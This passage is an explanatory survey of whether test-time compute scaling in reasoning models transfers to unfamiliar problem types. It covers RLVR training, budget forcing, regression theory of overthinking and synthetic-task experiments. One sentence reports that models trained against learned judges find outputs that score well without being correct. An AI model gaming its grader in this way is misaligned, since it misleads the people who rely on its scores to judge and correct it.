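# Whether Test-Time Compute Scaling Transfers to Problem Types Unlike Those Seen in Training

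## Reasoning models, thinking budgets and unfamiliar problems

Test-time compute is the computation a language model uses to answer a question after its training has ended. Test-time compute scaling means increasing that computation to get better answers, most often by letting the model write more before it commits to one. The text between the question and the answer is called a chain of thought, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long one. OpenAI's o1 brought reasoning models to wide attention in 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, with an account of its training. Xia, Qin and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* that both models' accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) generated, so each doubling of the length added about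 the same number of points.

Researchers have measured this gain mostly on mathematics and programming, the same subjects on which developers mostly train reasoning models. The results therefore do not show whether longer thinking helps with hard problems in general or only with the kinds of problem the model has practised.

### Training a reasoning model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and whose complete training data are public. Two further methods then teach the model to produce long chains of thought. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate given solutions, usually written by a stronger reasoning model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR),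 the model attempts a problem several times without being given a solution, a program checks each final answer, and the training update makes the successful attempts more probable.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simple form of RLVR. DeepSeek started with a pretrained model that had not undergone SFT and sampled 16 attempts at each question. It rewarded each attempt for a correct answer and for presenting the reasoning and answer in the required format. The algorithm then compared each attempt with the others at the same question. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, received the "advantage"

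$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

and the update raised the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowered that of the rest. Take correctness alone, scored 1 or 0, and suppose that four of the 16 attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 fail, they are all equally good and the question teaches nothing. RLVR can therefore only strengthen what the model already manages some of the time.

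Over the training run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The chains of thought also grew longer, although the model was not rewarded for length, and the model checked earlier steps and switched to alternative approaches more often. One would hope to see these habits carry over to other subjects.

The released R1 model was trained with SFT as well as RLVR. Of the 804,745 examples in its main SFT set, 395,285 were maths and 211,129 were code, together about 75%. Science and logic made up little more than 1% each. Maths and code make up about two-thirds of Olmo 3's SFT examples and half of its RLVR prompts. More recent mixes are broader but keep this emphasis. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists six domains for reinforcement learning, and maths is the largest, at 28% of the mix for the thinking model.

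The reason is that a numerical answer can be checked against a reference, and a program can be run against tests. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, RLVR applies only where an output can be verified objectively, which excludes most essays, legal opinions and business plans. A second language model can act as the judge instead, but this has worked less well. DeepSeek did not use learned judges for its reasoning tasks because models under heavy training tend to find outputs that score well with the judge without being right. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports that training a model only on science tasks graded by a language model brought no meaningful improvement on GPQA-Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. The paper could not determine whether the grader or the choice of training questions was at fault.

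### Ways to spend test-time compute

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, distinguish three ways of spending the extra computation, and each fails differently.

The model can write one longer chain of reasoning. All the extra compute goes into extending, checking or revising that chain, so if it starts from a misconception, only a revision later in the same chain can correct it.

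The model can also produce many separate answers, from which a vote or a checker picks one. Researchers often report pass@k for this method, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@k rises easily with more samples. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten, 20 attempts will include at least one correct answer about 88% of the time. But the vote or checker still has to pick out the correct answer, and a vote will miss it if a wrong answer appears more often. Xia and colleagues therefore warn that a rising pass@k doesn't necessarily mean better answers in practice.

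The remaining option is search, in which a scoring rule rates unfinished solutions and the software extends the promising ones and drops the others. If it drops every unfinished solution that could have led to a correct answer, no amount of later computation will produce one.

Sampling and search work with any language model, including one with no reasoning training. A single long chain of thought depends on behaviors learned through SFT or RLVR, so the question of transfer matters most for this method.

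The thinking budget is the number of tokens, or the effort setting, allowed for a model's chain of thought. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing, a way to impose the budget from outside the model, along with a model also named s1. A model normally ends its chain of thought with a special marker. To shorten the chain, the software inserts the marker at the limit, and the model has to answer from what it has written so far. To lengthen it, the software suppresses the marker and appends a word such as "Wait", and the model continues. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after the added "Wait" and found three. A variant in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) keeps adding "Wait" until the chain reaches an exact number of tokens.

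Developers can also build the control into the model. Hariri and colleagues mention Qwen3, which has separate thinking and non-thinking modes and a control for the reasoning budget. Other products offer effort levels such as low and high. Asking in the prompt for a certain number of tokens is unreliable unless the model has been trained to keep to a stated length.

The way the thinking budget is set affects what an accuracy measurement means. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) traced the rise in accuracy under budget forcing mainly, perhaps entirely, to the low-budget end, where the software cuts reasoning chains short. Adding "Wait" gave inconsistent results, and accuracy could rise at the fourth addition and fall at the fifth. An overall rise in accuracy of this kind is good evidence that interrupting a model hurts, but much weaker evidence that a model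 gains from thinking longer than it otherwise would.

### Accuracy at a fixed budget and the budget gain

A test-time scaling curve plots accuracy against test-time compute for one model on one set of problems. Hariri and colleagues write it as

$$G(B) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{P},\, \xi}\left[U_x(\hat{o}_B(x;\xi))\right]$$

Here $x$ is a problem drawn from a distribution of problems $\mathcal{P}$, $\hat{o}_B$ is the output produced within budget $B$, $U_x$ is its score (in the simplest case, 1 if correct and 0 if not), and $\xi$ is the randomness in sampling. The curve depends on $\mathcal{P}$ as well as on the model, so it may have a different shape for a different set of problems.

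The budget gain is the change in accuracy, $G(B_2) - G(B_1)$, when only the thinking budget increases, from $B_1$ to $B_2$. People often confuse whether a model is accurate on new problems at a fixed budget with whether the budget gain persists on those problems. The answer can be yes to one and no to the other. As an example with invented figures, suppose models A and B were both trained to reason on algebra, and the new problems are about scheduling trains on a single track.

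| Model and problems | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | Budget gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, algebra | 50% | 65% | 80% | +30 points |
| A, train scheduling | 60% | 61% | 60% | 0 |
| B, algebra | 50% | 65% | 80% | +30 points |
| B, train scheduling | 15% | 30% | 45% | +30 points |

Model A is the more accurate scheduler at every budget in the table, but raising its budget from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens did not improve its scheduling accuracy, though it still failed 40% of the problems. Perhaps its pretraining text included many railway puzzles, and it finds the method either immediately or not at all. Model B starts with low accuracy but gains as much from each quadrupling of the budget on scheduling as it does on algebra. Testing both models only at 16,000 tokens would miss this difference and suggest that A generalizes well and B does not. If B's gains continued, it would match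 A at 64,000 tokens, but the table does not establish that they would.

Most published scores are relevant only to the first question. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, tested all their models and competitors with a context limit of about 32,000 tokens, and noted that some would probably do better with more. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it doesn't show the slope of each curve. Even a flat curve is hard to interpret, since curves also go flat when the problems are so easy that a short chain is enough, or so hard that the model almost never reaches a solution.

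### Kinds of unfamiliar problem

A problem is out-of-distribution when it differs from the training data in some stated respect. The respect must be stated because the same problem can be familiar in one way and new in another. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) distinguish task, length and format. Domain, difficulty and language are also worth distinguishing. A task family here means a set of problems that share a structure and a method of solution.

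| Respect | Training problems | New problem |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Mathematics | Whether a clause in a lease binds the tenant |
| Task family | Greatest common divisors | The shortest route through a road network |
| Difficulty | School-competition algebra | Olympiad algebra |
| Length | Sums of five numbers | Sums of 50 numbers |
| Format | Equations in symbols | The same equations written out in words |
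| Language | Questions in English and Chinese | The same questions in Swahili |

A change of format or language doesn't change how a problem is solved, so a failure there suggests that the model has trouble reading the question. A new task family may require a method the model never practised. Difficulty and length often change together. Length is also tied to the thinking budget, because a chain of thought much longer than any in training is itself out-of-distribution, even if the problem is ordinary. In the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning, for example, DeepSeek capped attempts at 32,768 tokens.

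Zhao and colleagues propose measuring how far test problems differ from training problems by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Their theorem bounds the expected error on test problems by the sum of the training error, a term proportional to this distance, and a term that shrinks as the training sample grows. The definition is exact but of little practical help with large models, because any problem family wholly absent from training has a distance of 1, however similar it is to something in the data, and at that distance the bound places no limit on the error.

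It is usually impossible to compute how far a problem is from the training data, because that requires knowing the training distribution. Pretraining text runs to trillions of tokens and contains all kinds of puzzles, textbooks and exam papers. Developers do search for overlap with their tests. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, removed post-training examples that shared at least half of a test question's eight-word sequences, with some exceptions for stock phrases. Such a search finds copied text but misses the same kind of problem in other words. The stages of training also overlap, since Olmo 3 was trained on written-out reasoning before its SFT began. Training described as "maths and code" can include other subjects too. R1's reinforcement learning data had 15,000 logic questions, among them ciphers and grid-deduction puzzles, which a tester might easily have picked as unfamiliar.

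For other models, any claim that a problem is unlike the training data is a guess, though some guesses are better supported than others. Ettinger and colleagues note that the leading open research on RLVR builds on models with public weights but undisclosed pretraining data. OpenAI also did not disclose its method for o1.

### Two expectations

Interconnects' *Why reasoning models will generalize*, an essay from early 2025, argues that training teaches general procedures, such as checking a step, backtracking from a dead end, and spending more effort on a harder problem, and that a skill of allocating compute should be useful almost anywhere. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) offers some support. Reinforcement learning on a set of mathematics prompts with almost no programming in it raised accuracy on HumanEval, a coding test, by 24.4 points. However, that result compares a model before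 and after training and does not directly measure the gain from a larger thinking budget.

Zhao and colleagues hold the opposite view, that chains of thought reproduce patterns tied to the training problems and lose their value as the test problems become less similar. On the first view, the curve should keep climbing on a new task family, even from a low start, while on the second it should flatten, however fluent the longer chain looks. An intermediate result is also possible, because a habit of checking might carry over to a problem for which the model lacks some necessary skill. The outcome would then depend on what checking can achieve without that skill.

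## Mathematical models of longer reasoning when training missed a skill

In a small mathematical model, researchers can deliberately leave a skill out of training and calculate how longer reasoning affects the error.

*Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2025) builds such a model from linear regression. Each problem has $d$ hidden numbers, called the weights $w$, and the prompt gives example inputs and outputs. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, and its output is the sum of those numbers after multiplying each by its weight. For instance, if (1, 2) gives 8 and (3, 1) gives 9, the weights must be 2 and 3. The model has to output the weights, which differ in every prompt, so it can't memorize them and must learn a method of estimating them.

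Within one task, the inputs always vary in the same pattern, which the covariance matrix $\Lambda$ describes. They may vary widely in one direction (a fixed combination of the $d$ numbers, such as the first minus the second) and hardly at all in another. The eigenvectors of $\Lambda$ are the directions, and its eigenvalues are the variances along them. The examples reveal a lot about the weights in directions where the variance is large. Javanmard and colleagues interpret each direction as a skill and its eigenvalue as how strongly the task draws on that skill. Training has missed a skill if the new task's inputs vary a lot in a direction where the training inputs varied little.

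### One update, repeated k times

The learner is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the component with which language models combine information from different parts of a text. During training it starts with an estimate of zero and has to produce the weights in one step, with no chain of thought. Javanmard and colleagues proved that training from a suitable starting point reaches the best possible solution, which contains the matrix

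$$\Gamma = \left(1+\tfrac{1}{n}\right)\Lambda + \tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)\, I$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples in a training prompt, $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues of $\Lambda$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When prompts are long, $\Gamma$ is close to $\Lambda$, so the model has in effect stored how much its training inputs varied in each direction. The second term adds the same amount to every direction and shrinks as $n$ grows.

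At test time the model gets a chain of thought. Its estimate goes back into the prompt, it produces a new estimate, and this happens $k$ times. Each step computes

$$w_{i+1} = w_i - \Gamma^{-1}\hat{\Sigma}\,(w_i - w)$$

where $\hat{\Sigma}$ is the covariance of the inputs in the test prompt. The model doesn't know the true $w$, but it can compute the product $\hat{\Sigma}(w_i - w)$ from the examples, by comparing the outputs its current estimate implies with the outputs in the prompt. This product is the gradient of the squared prediction error. Newton's method, a standard way of minimizing a function, divides the gradient by the function's curvature to decide how far to move. The learned update divides by $\Gamma$, which approximates the curvature of the training tasks, so Javanmard and colleagues call it a pseudo-Newton method. On a new task the model still divides by the old curvature.

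Subtracting $w$ from both sides shows that every step multiplies the remaining error by the same matrix, so that after $k$ steps

$$w - w_k = (I - \Gamma^{-1}\hat{\Sigma})^k\, w$$

If the test task is the same as the training task and the test prompt is long, the expected squared error is at most about

$$d\left(1+\frac{n}{1+\mathrm{Hard}(\Lambda)}\right)^{-2k}, \qquad \mathrm{Hard}(\Lambda)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{\lambda_{\min}(\Lambda)}$$

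The hardness of a task is its total variance divided by its smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$. A task is hard if it includes a skill that its examples seldom exercise. A task with ten directions of equal variance has a hardness of 10. If the variances instead fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, the hardness is about 29. With 20 examples per training prompt, the bound falls below a thousandth of its starting value after four steps on the equal-variance task and seven on the uneven one. More thinking can also make up for fewer examples per training prompt. With 10 examples instead of 20, the equal-variance task needs six steps rather than four. A larger thinking budget therefore helps reliably on familiar tasks, and harder tasks need a larger one.

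### When more steps help and when they harm

Now let the target task have a different covariance, $\Sigma$. Consider a single direction, and let $r$ be the target task's strength in that direction divided by the strength the model learned in training (the corresponding eigenvalue of $\Gamma$). If the test prompt is long enough for its sample covariance to match $\Sigma$, $k$ steps multiply the squared error in this direction by

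$$(1-r)^{2k}$$

| $r$ | Squared error after 1 step | After 5 steps | Behavior of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 of the start | 0.60 | Creeps toward the answer |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 | Covers half the remaining distance each time |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Arrives in one step |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 | Overshoots by half the distance, then settles |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Jumps back and forth without improving |
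| 2.5 | 2.25 | 58 | Overshoots further each time |

More steps help when $r$ is between 0 and 2 and harm when it exceeds 2. The asymmetry comes from dividing by $\Gamma$. In a direction where training inputs varied little, a large error produced only a small gradient during training, so the model learned to take large steps. If the new task varies strongly in that direction, the gradient is also large, and the step overshoots.

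When $r$ is near 0, training covered the direction well and the new task hardly uses it. The gradient is then small, so each correction is too small, but it still reduces the error. At $r = 0.05$, it takes 68 steps to reduce the squared error to a thousandth of its starting value. Progress stops only when $r$ is exactly 0, because the prompt then contains no information about that direction.

A real task has many directions, and its total error is the sum of the errors in all of them. Suppose that nine directions have $r = 0.5$, one has $r = 2.5$, and each starts with a squared error of 1. The total falls from 10 to 4.5 after one step, so a test that stopped there would record an improvement, but it then rises to 5.6 after two steps, 11.5 after three and about 58 after five. One badly covered skill is therefore enough to turn a gain into overthinking, a loss of accuracy caused by a longer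 chain of thought.

Javanmard and colleagues state the condition for all directions together and describe the harmful case as one where training underrepresents some directions the task needs. The single-direction formula sets a stricter condition for harm: extra steps still help when a skill is somewhat underrepresented, for example at $r = 1.5$.

In simulations with ten-dimensional inputs, the training variances fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, while the test inputs varied equally in every direction, scaled to the same average squared length. More steps raised the error of both the linear-attention model and a small network of the GPT-2 type (the design of an early OpenAI language model), which had 9.5 million parameters and was trained from scratch on the regression problems. This network is nonlinear and used a chain of thought during training too, so the effect does not depend on the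 simplifications that make the theory solvable. An experiment with Qwen language models fine-tuned on mathematics problems gave results consistent with these.

In these simulations, longer prompts reduced the error when training and test inputs matched and increased it when they didn't. The formula for $\Gamma$ helps explain this, because its second term strengthens the weak directions by an amount that shrinks as $n$ grows. For the weakest of the ten directions, $r$ is about 1.2 with 20 examples per prompt, 1.7 with 40 and 2.9 with an unlimited number. But the first two values are below 2, where the long-prompt formula implies no harm. Chance variation probably explains the rest of the harm, since 20 examples give only a rough estimate of ten directions, and some will look much stronger in a given prompt than they are on average. The theorem assumes far longer test prompts than that, so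 the simulations support the general pattern better than the exact threshold.

The choice of training tasks alone can determine whether more reasoning steps help or hurt. In another simulation, with 1,000 dimensions, Javanmard and colleagues chose among 200 training tasks to prepare a model for a hard target task that drew on every direction. More steps reduced the error when they weighted the tasks so that the mixture matched the target's covariance, but increased it when they sampled all the tasks equally or used only the easy ones. The best mixture favored tasks that were hard and covered many directions.

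Later training can correct what pretraining missed. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) added a second stage of training to the same regression model. Supervised fine-tuning worked best when its examples lay in the directions that pretraining had missed. These are also the hardest examples for the pretrained model. Fine-tuning on them corrected the model's update in those directions and left the rest unchanged. The paper's version of reinforcement learning only compares the final estimate with the true weights, without sampling attempts, so it is a looser model of how developers train reasoning models.

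### Overthinking without a change of task

In the work described so far, longer reasoning does harm when training and test don't match. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) showed that it can also fail when they do. Its inputs vary equally in every direction, both in training and at test time. But training includes only a limited number of tasks, whereas Javanmard and colleagues assumed an unlimited number. A task now means one set of weights with its examples.

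Two ratios determine the outcome. Task diversity, $\tau$, is the number of training tasks divided by the number of unknown weights. Context length, $\alpha$, is the number of examples in a prompt divided by the number of unknown weights. When all three numbers are large, the error $\mathcal{E}_t$ after many steps $t$ follows

$$\mathcal{E}_t - \mathcal{E}_\infty \approx K\, t^{-1/2} \rho^{\,t}$$

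where $K$ is a constant, $\mathcal{E}_\infty$ is a limiting value, and the growth factor $\rho$ depends on $\tau$, $\alpha$ and the noise in the training outputs. If $\rho$ is below 1, repetition shrinks the error, and if it is above 1, repetition eventually magnifies it. The two cases meet at a critical diversity $\tau_c$.

| Regime | Condition | Effect of more steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential gain | $\tau > \tau_c$, $\alpha > 1$ | Each step removes a roughly constant share of the error, down to zero |
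| Polynomial gain | $\tau = \tau_c$, $\alpha > 1$ | The error still goes to zero, but ever more slowly |
| Saturation | $\tau > \tau_c$, $\alpha < 1$ | The error settles at a level above zero |
| Overthinking | $\tau < \tau_c$ | The error may fall at first, then grows |

Repeating the learned update is safe only if the training tasks were diverse enough. With few training tasks, the update fits the peculiarities of those tasks, and its errors are negligible in one step but compound over many. Context length limits how much repetition can help. When a prompt has half as many examples as unknown weights, the examples do not determine all the weights, so half of the initial error remains no matter how long the model reasons, even with unlimited training diversity.

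Without noise, the formula for the critical diversity reduces to

$$\tau_c = 1+\frac{\alpha+3}{\alpha(\alpha-1)} \;\;(\alpha>1), \qquad \tau_c = 1+\frac{1+3\alpha}{1-\alpha} \;\;(\alpha<1)$$

With 50 unknown weights and 100 examples per prompt, $\alpha$ is 2 and $\tau_c$ is 3.5, so the model needs more than about 175 training tasks. With 200 examples, it needs only about 80. The requirement grows without limit near $\alpha = 1$, where there are about as many examples as unknowns. More information in the prompt can therefore make long reasoning worse. For example, with 500 training tasks, performance saturates harmlessly on prompts with 25 examples, but prompts with 45 examples are well inside the overthinking regime.

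Below the critical diversity, there is an optimal number of steps. Near the boundary, this number is inversely proportional to the remaining gap, $\tau_c - \tau$, so halving the gap doubles it. The benefit is small, though, because the lowest achievable error is inversely proportional to only the square root of the optimal number. When that number doubles, the error falls by about 29%.

The derivation uses standard but not fully rigorous methods from random matrix theory, and its results agree closely with numerical experiments. Takanami and Pehlevan also trained less restricted models, including one with softmax attention, which ordinary language models use. Gain, saturation and overthinking all appeared roughly where predicted, although the softmax model's error fell more gradually.

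This makes test-time scaling curves harder to interpret. We would expect performance to worsen with more compute on an unfamiliar task, but in this model it also worsens on a familiar task after training on too few examples of it. A flat curve may mean only that the prompt lacks the necessary information.

### Chains made of different steps

Both regression models apply the same operation at every step, but chains of thought usually break a problem into different parts. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyzes that case. In its framework, a rule turns a question into a series of smaller ones, and the model answers each in turn. For 7 × 26, the smaller questions are 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. A model trained only on single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition can solve the problem this way without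 having seen one like it.

The main result shows that the average error of the final answer is at most the sum of two parts. The first is the error the model would make on the last small question if every earlier step had been right. This error is small when the chain of thought has turned an unfamiliar question into familiar ones, which is how the chain helps. The second is the error added when earlier mistakes lead the model to a different last question from the one it should be answering.

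Zhang and colleagues bound the loss in score by the product of three quantities: the largest error the model makes on any single question; the sensitivity of the score, the answers and the following questions to small changes; and an amplification factor that depends on the number of steps. In the simplest case, that factor is a sum of powers of a single ratio, which measures how much of a discrepancy one step passes on to the next. With ten steps, the factor is about 2 at a ratio of 0.5, 9 at a ratio of 1, and about 75 at a ratio of 1.5. The ratio plays the same role as $|1-r|$ in the regression model. Some constructed examples reach the bound exactly, so nobody can tighten it without further assumptions.

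If any of the three sensitivities has no limit, the loss can be as large as the scoring scale permits, even for a model that is almost exactly right on every question. High accuracy on single steps therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy over a long chain. The framework also fixes the number of steps in advance and takes the rule for splitting up the question as given, although finding that rule may be the difficult part of a truly unfamiliar problem.

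In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) distinguished two ways a problem can be new. If only the combination of steps is new, the error on the whole problem is at most a fixed multiple of the summed errors on the steps. That multiple does not grow with the length of the chain, although the sum can. If the steps themselves differ from those in training, the bound gains a penalty for each step, equal to the most the change could alter the error of any model of the kind studied.

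They tested the first case by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on strings of six symbols and five operations such as reversing or rotating the string. After training on three-step problems with the intermediate steps written out, it solved 99% of new three-step problems and 79% of nine-step ones. Without written steps, it solved 76% and 5%. After training on single steps alone, it solved 92% of three-step problems but only 22% of nine-step ones. If each step had failed independently at the rate implied by the three-step score, accuracy at nine steps would have been about 77%. So knowing the individual operations did not ensure that the model could carry out a long sequence of them. These experiments varied the length of the problem rather than the thinking budget, and the theory doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

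### From these models to language models

The regression results are exact, but the learner they describe differs from a reasoning model in ways that affect the conclusion. Its error has no upper limit, so it can grow 58-fold. A language model that answers a question wrongly can't become more wrong by thinking longer, though it can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A missing skill also means something different in the regression model, where the correction always points toward the answer but is the wrong size. A language model that lacks a method may have nothing to point it in the right direction, in which case longer reasoning would leave its accuracy flat rather than reduce it.

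The regression model also repeats one fixed update, whereas a chain of thought in words can change its approach partway. Looped language models are closer to the regression model because they run the same block of layers several times before producing each token. Extra loops are their form of test-time compute. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, found that the accuracy of one such model, Ouro-1.4B, on school mathematics problems had fallen 20.47% from its peak after eight loops. Training the model with a varying number of loops and a penalty on the spectral radius of the update reduced the drop to 8.26% and raised the peak. The spectral radius measures how strongly repeated passes magnify a small disturbance, and is the general counterpart of $|1-r|$. Another looped model, Huginn, settles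 into a stable state, and according to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) its performance holds steady or improves beyond the number of loops used in training. The mechanism in the theory thus occurs in real language models of this type. However, the test problems were ordinary mathematics, so these results are evidence about instability but provide little evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

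The regression learner cannot check its answer, although the prompt contains the examples it would need. When its estimates diverge, they fit those examples worse and worse, so a simple program that kept the best-fitting estimate would prevent most of the damage. In models of repeated guessing with a reliable checker, wrong guesses do no harm. Reasoning models do check their work at least some of the time. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves, for a simplified model that accepts or rejects each of its own steps, that checking raises the chance of a correct final answer if the model doesn't accept too many bad steps or reject too many good ones. Even a weak checker can therefore help. On an unfamiliar problem, however, those two error rates may be too high, because a model that never learned a skill may also be unable to recognize mistakes in it.

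Finally, the regression learner cannot choose when to stop, because the experimenter sets $k$. A reasoning model normally ends its own chain of thought, so it could in principle stop before the error starts to rise. However, *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports that reasoning models often reach the correct answer, keep writing and then abandon it, both on text-only problems and on problems with images. Stopping at the best moment would have brought large gains. The errors rarely came from arithmetic and more often from a drift in the logic or a new interpretation of the image. This process differs from a fixed update that overshoots, even if the resulting error curve looks the same.

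## Experiments that train on some synthetic tasks and test on others

Researchers get similar control over a language model's training data by using synthetic tasks, in which a program generates the problems and computes the answers. Because they know what the model was trained on, they can make the test problems differ in one respect at a time, for example by making them longer without changing how they are solved. They know all of the training data when they train a small model from scratch, but only the data from the last stage of training when they use a pretrained model. Even so, pretraining text is unlikely to contain many functions that the researchers have just invented.

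Almost all of these experiments keep the thinking budget fixed, so they measure accuracy at one budget but not how much a larger budget improves it. Their evidence about longer thinking comes mostly from the text that models write when they fail.

### A tiny model and two operations

Zhao and colleagues based their claim that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "mirage" on DataAlchemy, a set of problems about four-letter strings. One operation, ROT13, replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. The other moves the last letter of the string to the front. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the final one. The main model used the GPT-2 design with only four very narrow layers and about 50,000 parameters, excluding its vocabulary table.

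When the test used the same pair of operations as training, the model solved every problem. Zhao and colleagues then trained it on three of the four possible pairs and tested it on the fourth, ROT13 twice. Accuracy was 0.01%, even though the intermediate string was right every time. For ABCD, the correct chain is NOPQ and then ABCD again. In training, an initial ROT13 had always been followed by the shift, so the model probably wrote NOPQ and then shifted it to QNOP. Another model was trained on ROT13 and the shift in one order only, then tested on the reverse order. It got the intermediate string wrong but the final string right every time. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result, so the model could apply them in the order it had learned and still be correct.

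Changes in length and format lowered performance similarly. After training only on four-letter strings, the model solved no problems with three or five letters, and it tended to pad or trim its reasoning chain to the length seen in training. Training on two-step problems did not transfer to one-step or three-step problems. Inserting random tokens into the prompt also lowered accuracy, mainly when they disrupted the string or the names of the operations. None of these tests varied the thinking budget.

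These results support a narrower conclusion than the word "mirage" suggests. Some of the tests required information that training never supplied. For example, training only on the shift cannot teach a model what ROT13 does. When there are only three pairs to learn from, memorizing them also fits the data as well as learning the general rule, which is the problem of low task diversity that Takanami and Pehlevan analyzed. Fine-tuning on the new operations with about 0.015% of the unseen data was enough for the model to generalize quickly. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that only slightly widens the training distribution, but it also suggests that the model was missing very little.

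A model of this size may also not represent large pretrained models, which have read many descriptions of people applying a named procedure to something new. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models of several sizes and argue that it extends to large pretrained models, but they trained all the models in these experiments from scratch. Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026) later described the DataAlchemy work, in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, as also covering fine-tuned language models.

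Models trained from scratch can still generalize. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* pretrained a transformer on chains of simple symbol replacements, so that its pretraining distribution was fully known, and then rewarded it only for correct final answers. After this second stage, the transformer solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more samples. The experiment varied test-time compute through the number of attempts, not the length of each one.

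### What the training examples write down

In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks made up of several subtasks. Models trained only on questions and final answers were nearly perfect on familiar problems but failed badly on new combinations of subtasks, even after more than ten million examples. Models trained on written-out steps generalized better, especially when the steps were finer, and could match answer-only training with up to 80% less data. Because the comparison is between kinds of training data, it doesn't show whether more thinking time would help any of these models.

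Neuhaus and colleagues found that the format of the steps matters as well as their presence. They used FrozenLake, a grid maze in which the player must reach a treasure without stepping into a hole. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a pretrained model that accepts text and images, on 1,000 maps from 3×3 to 6×6 squares, and tested it on maps up to 10×10. Some training solutions described each move in words ("there is a hole above, so I will go left"). Others listed the coordinates of the player, treasure and holes after every move, with or without the description. One version of the solutions reproduced the steps of A*, a standard path-finding algorithm.

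With maps given as coordinates, models trained on solutions that combined coordinates and description reached 95% accuracy on familiar map sizes and 92% on larger ones. The A* version reached 98% and 89%. The treasure can be close to the player even on a larger map. When the distance between them also exceeded any in training, the accuracy of most models dropped towards zero as the maps grew, including models trained on answers alone or on descriptions alone. The best coordinate-based model averaged 83%. Training on several correct routes for each of the same 1,000 maps raised accuracy on this test to 91%.

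A plausible reason is that a description leaves the model to keep track of the player's position, while coordinates restate it after every move. With coordinates, each step looks like a step from training, however large the map is, and in the analysis by Zhang and colleagues a chain of thought helps only when this is true. Accuracy still fell sharply on mazes whose shortest route needed many turns, and recovered substantially only after further training on such mazes. Neuhaus and colleagues did not give any one model different thinking budgets, and the more successful formats also produced longer chains, so their experiment cannot separate the benefit of the format from that of the extra text.

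### Three kinds of new mathematics problem

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to mathematics. They wrote 40 problem generators, each with graded levels of complexity, in arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic, and used them to test three kinds of generalization.

| Kind | Example of a training problem | Example of a test problem |
|---|---|---|
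| Exploratory | Count the rectangles in an octagon | Count the rectangles in a dodecagon |
| Compositional | Find the greatest common divisor of two integers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative | Count the paths through a grid with scattered blocked cells | Count the paths when the blocked cells form a wall with one gap |

In the transformative example, training rewards careful case-by-case counting. Counting this way is laborious on the 10×10 test grid. But every path must go through the gap in the wall, so the paths differ only in the height at which they first move right, which gives ten paths.

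For each kind of generalization, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR on 1,000 problems from the two easiest levels. Exploratory generalization was the most successful. On logic puzzles about who lives in which house, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the trained levels and reached 83% at the next level up. Accuracy on geometry problems rose 31 points at the trained levels but only 8 points on harder problems.

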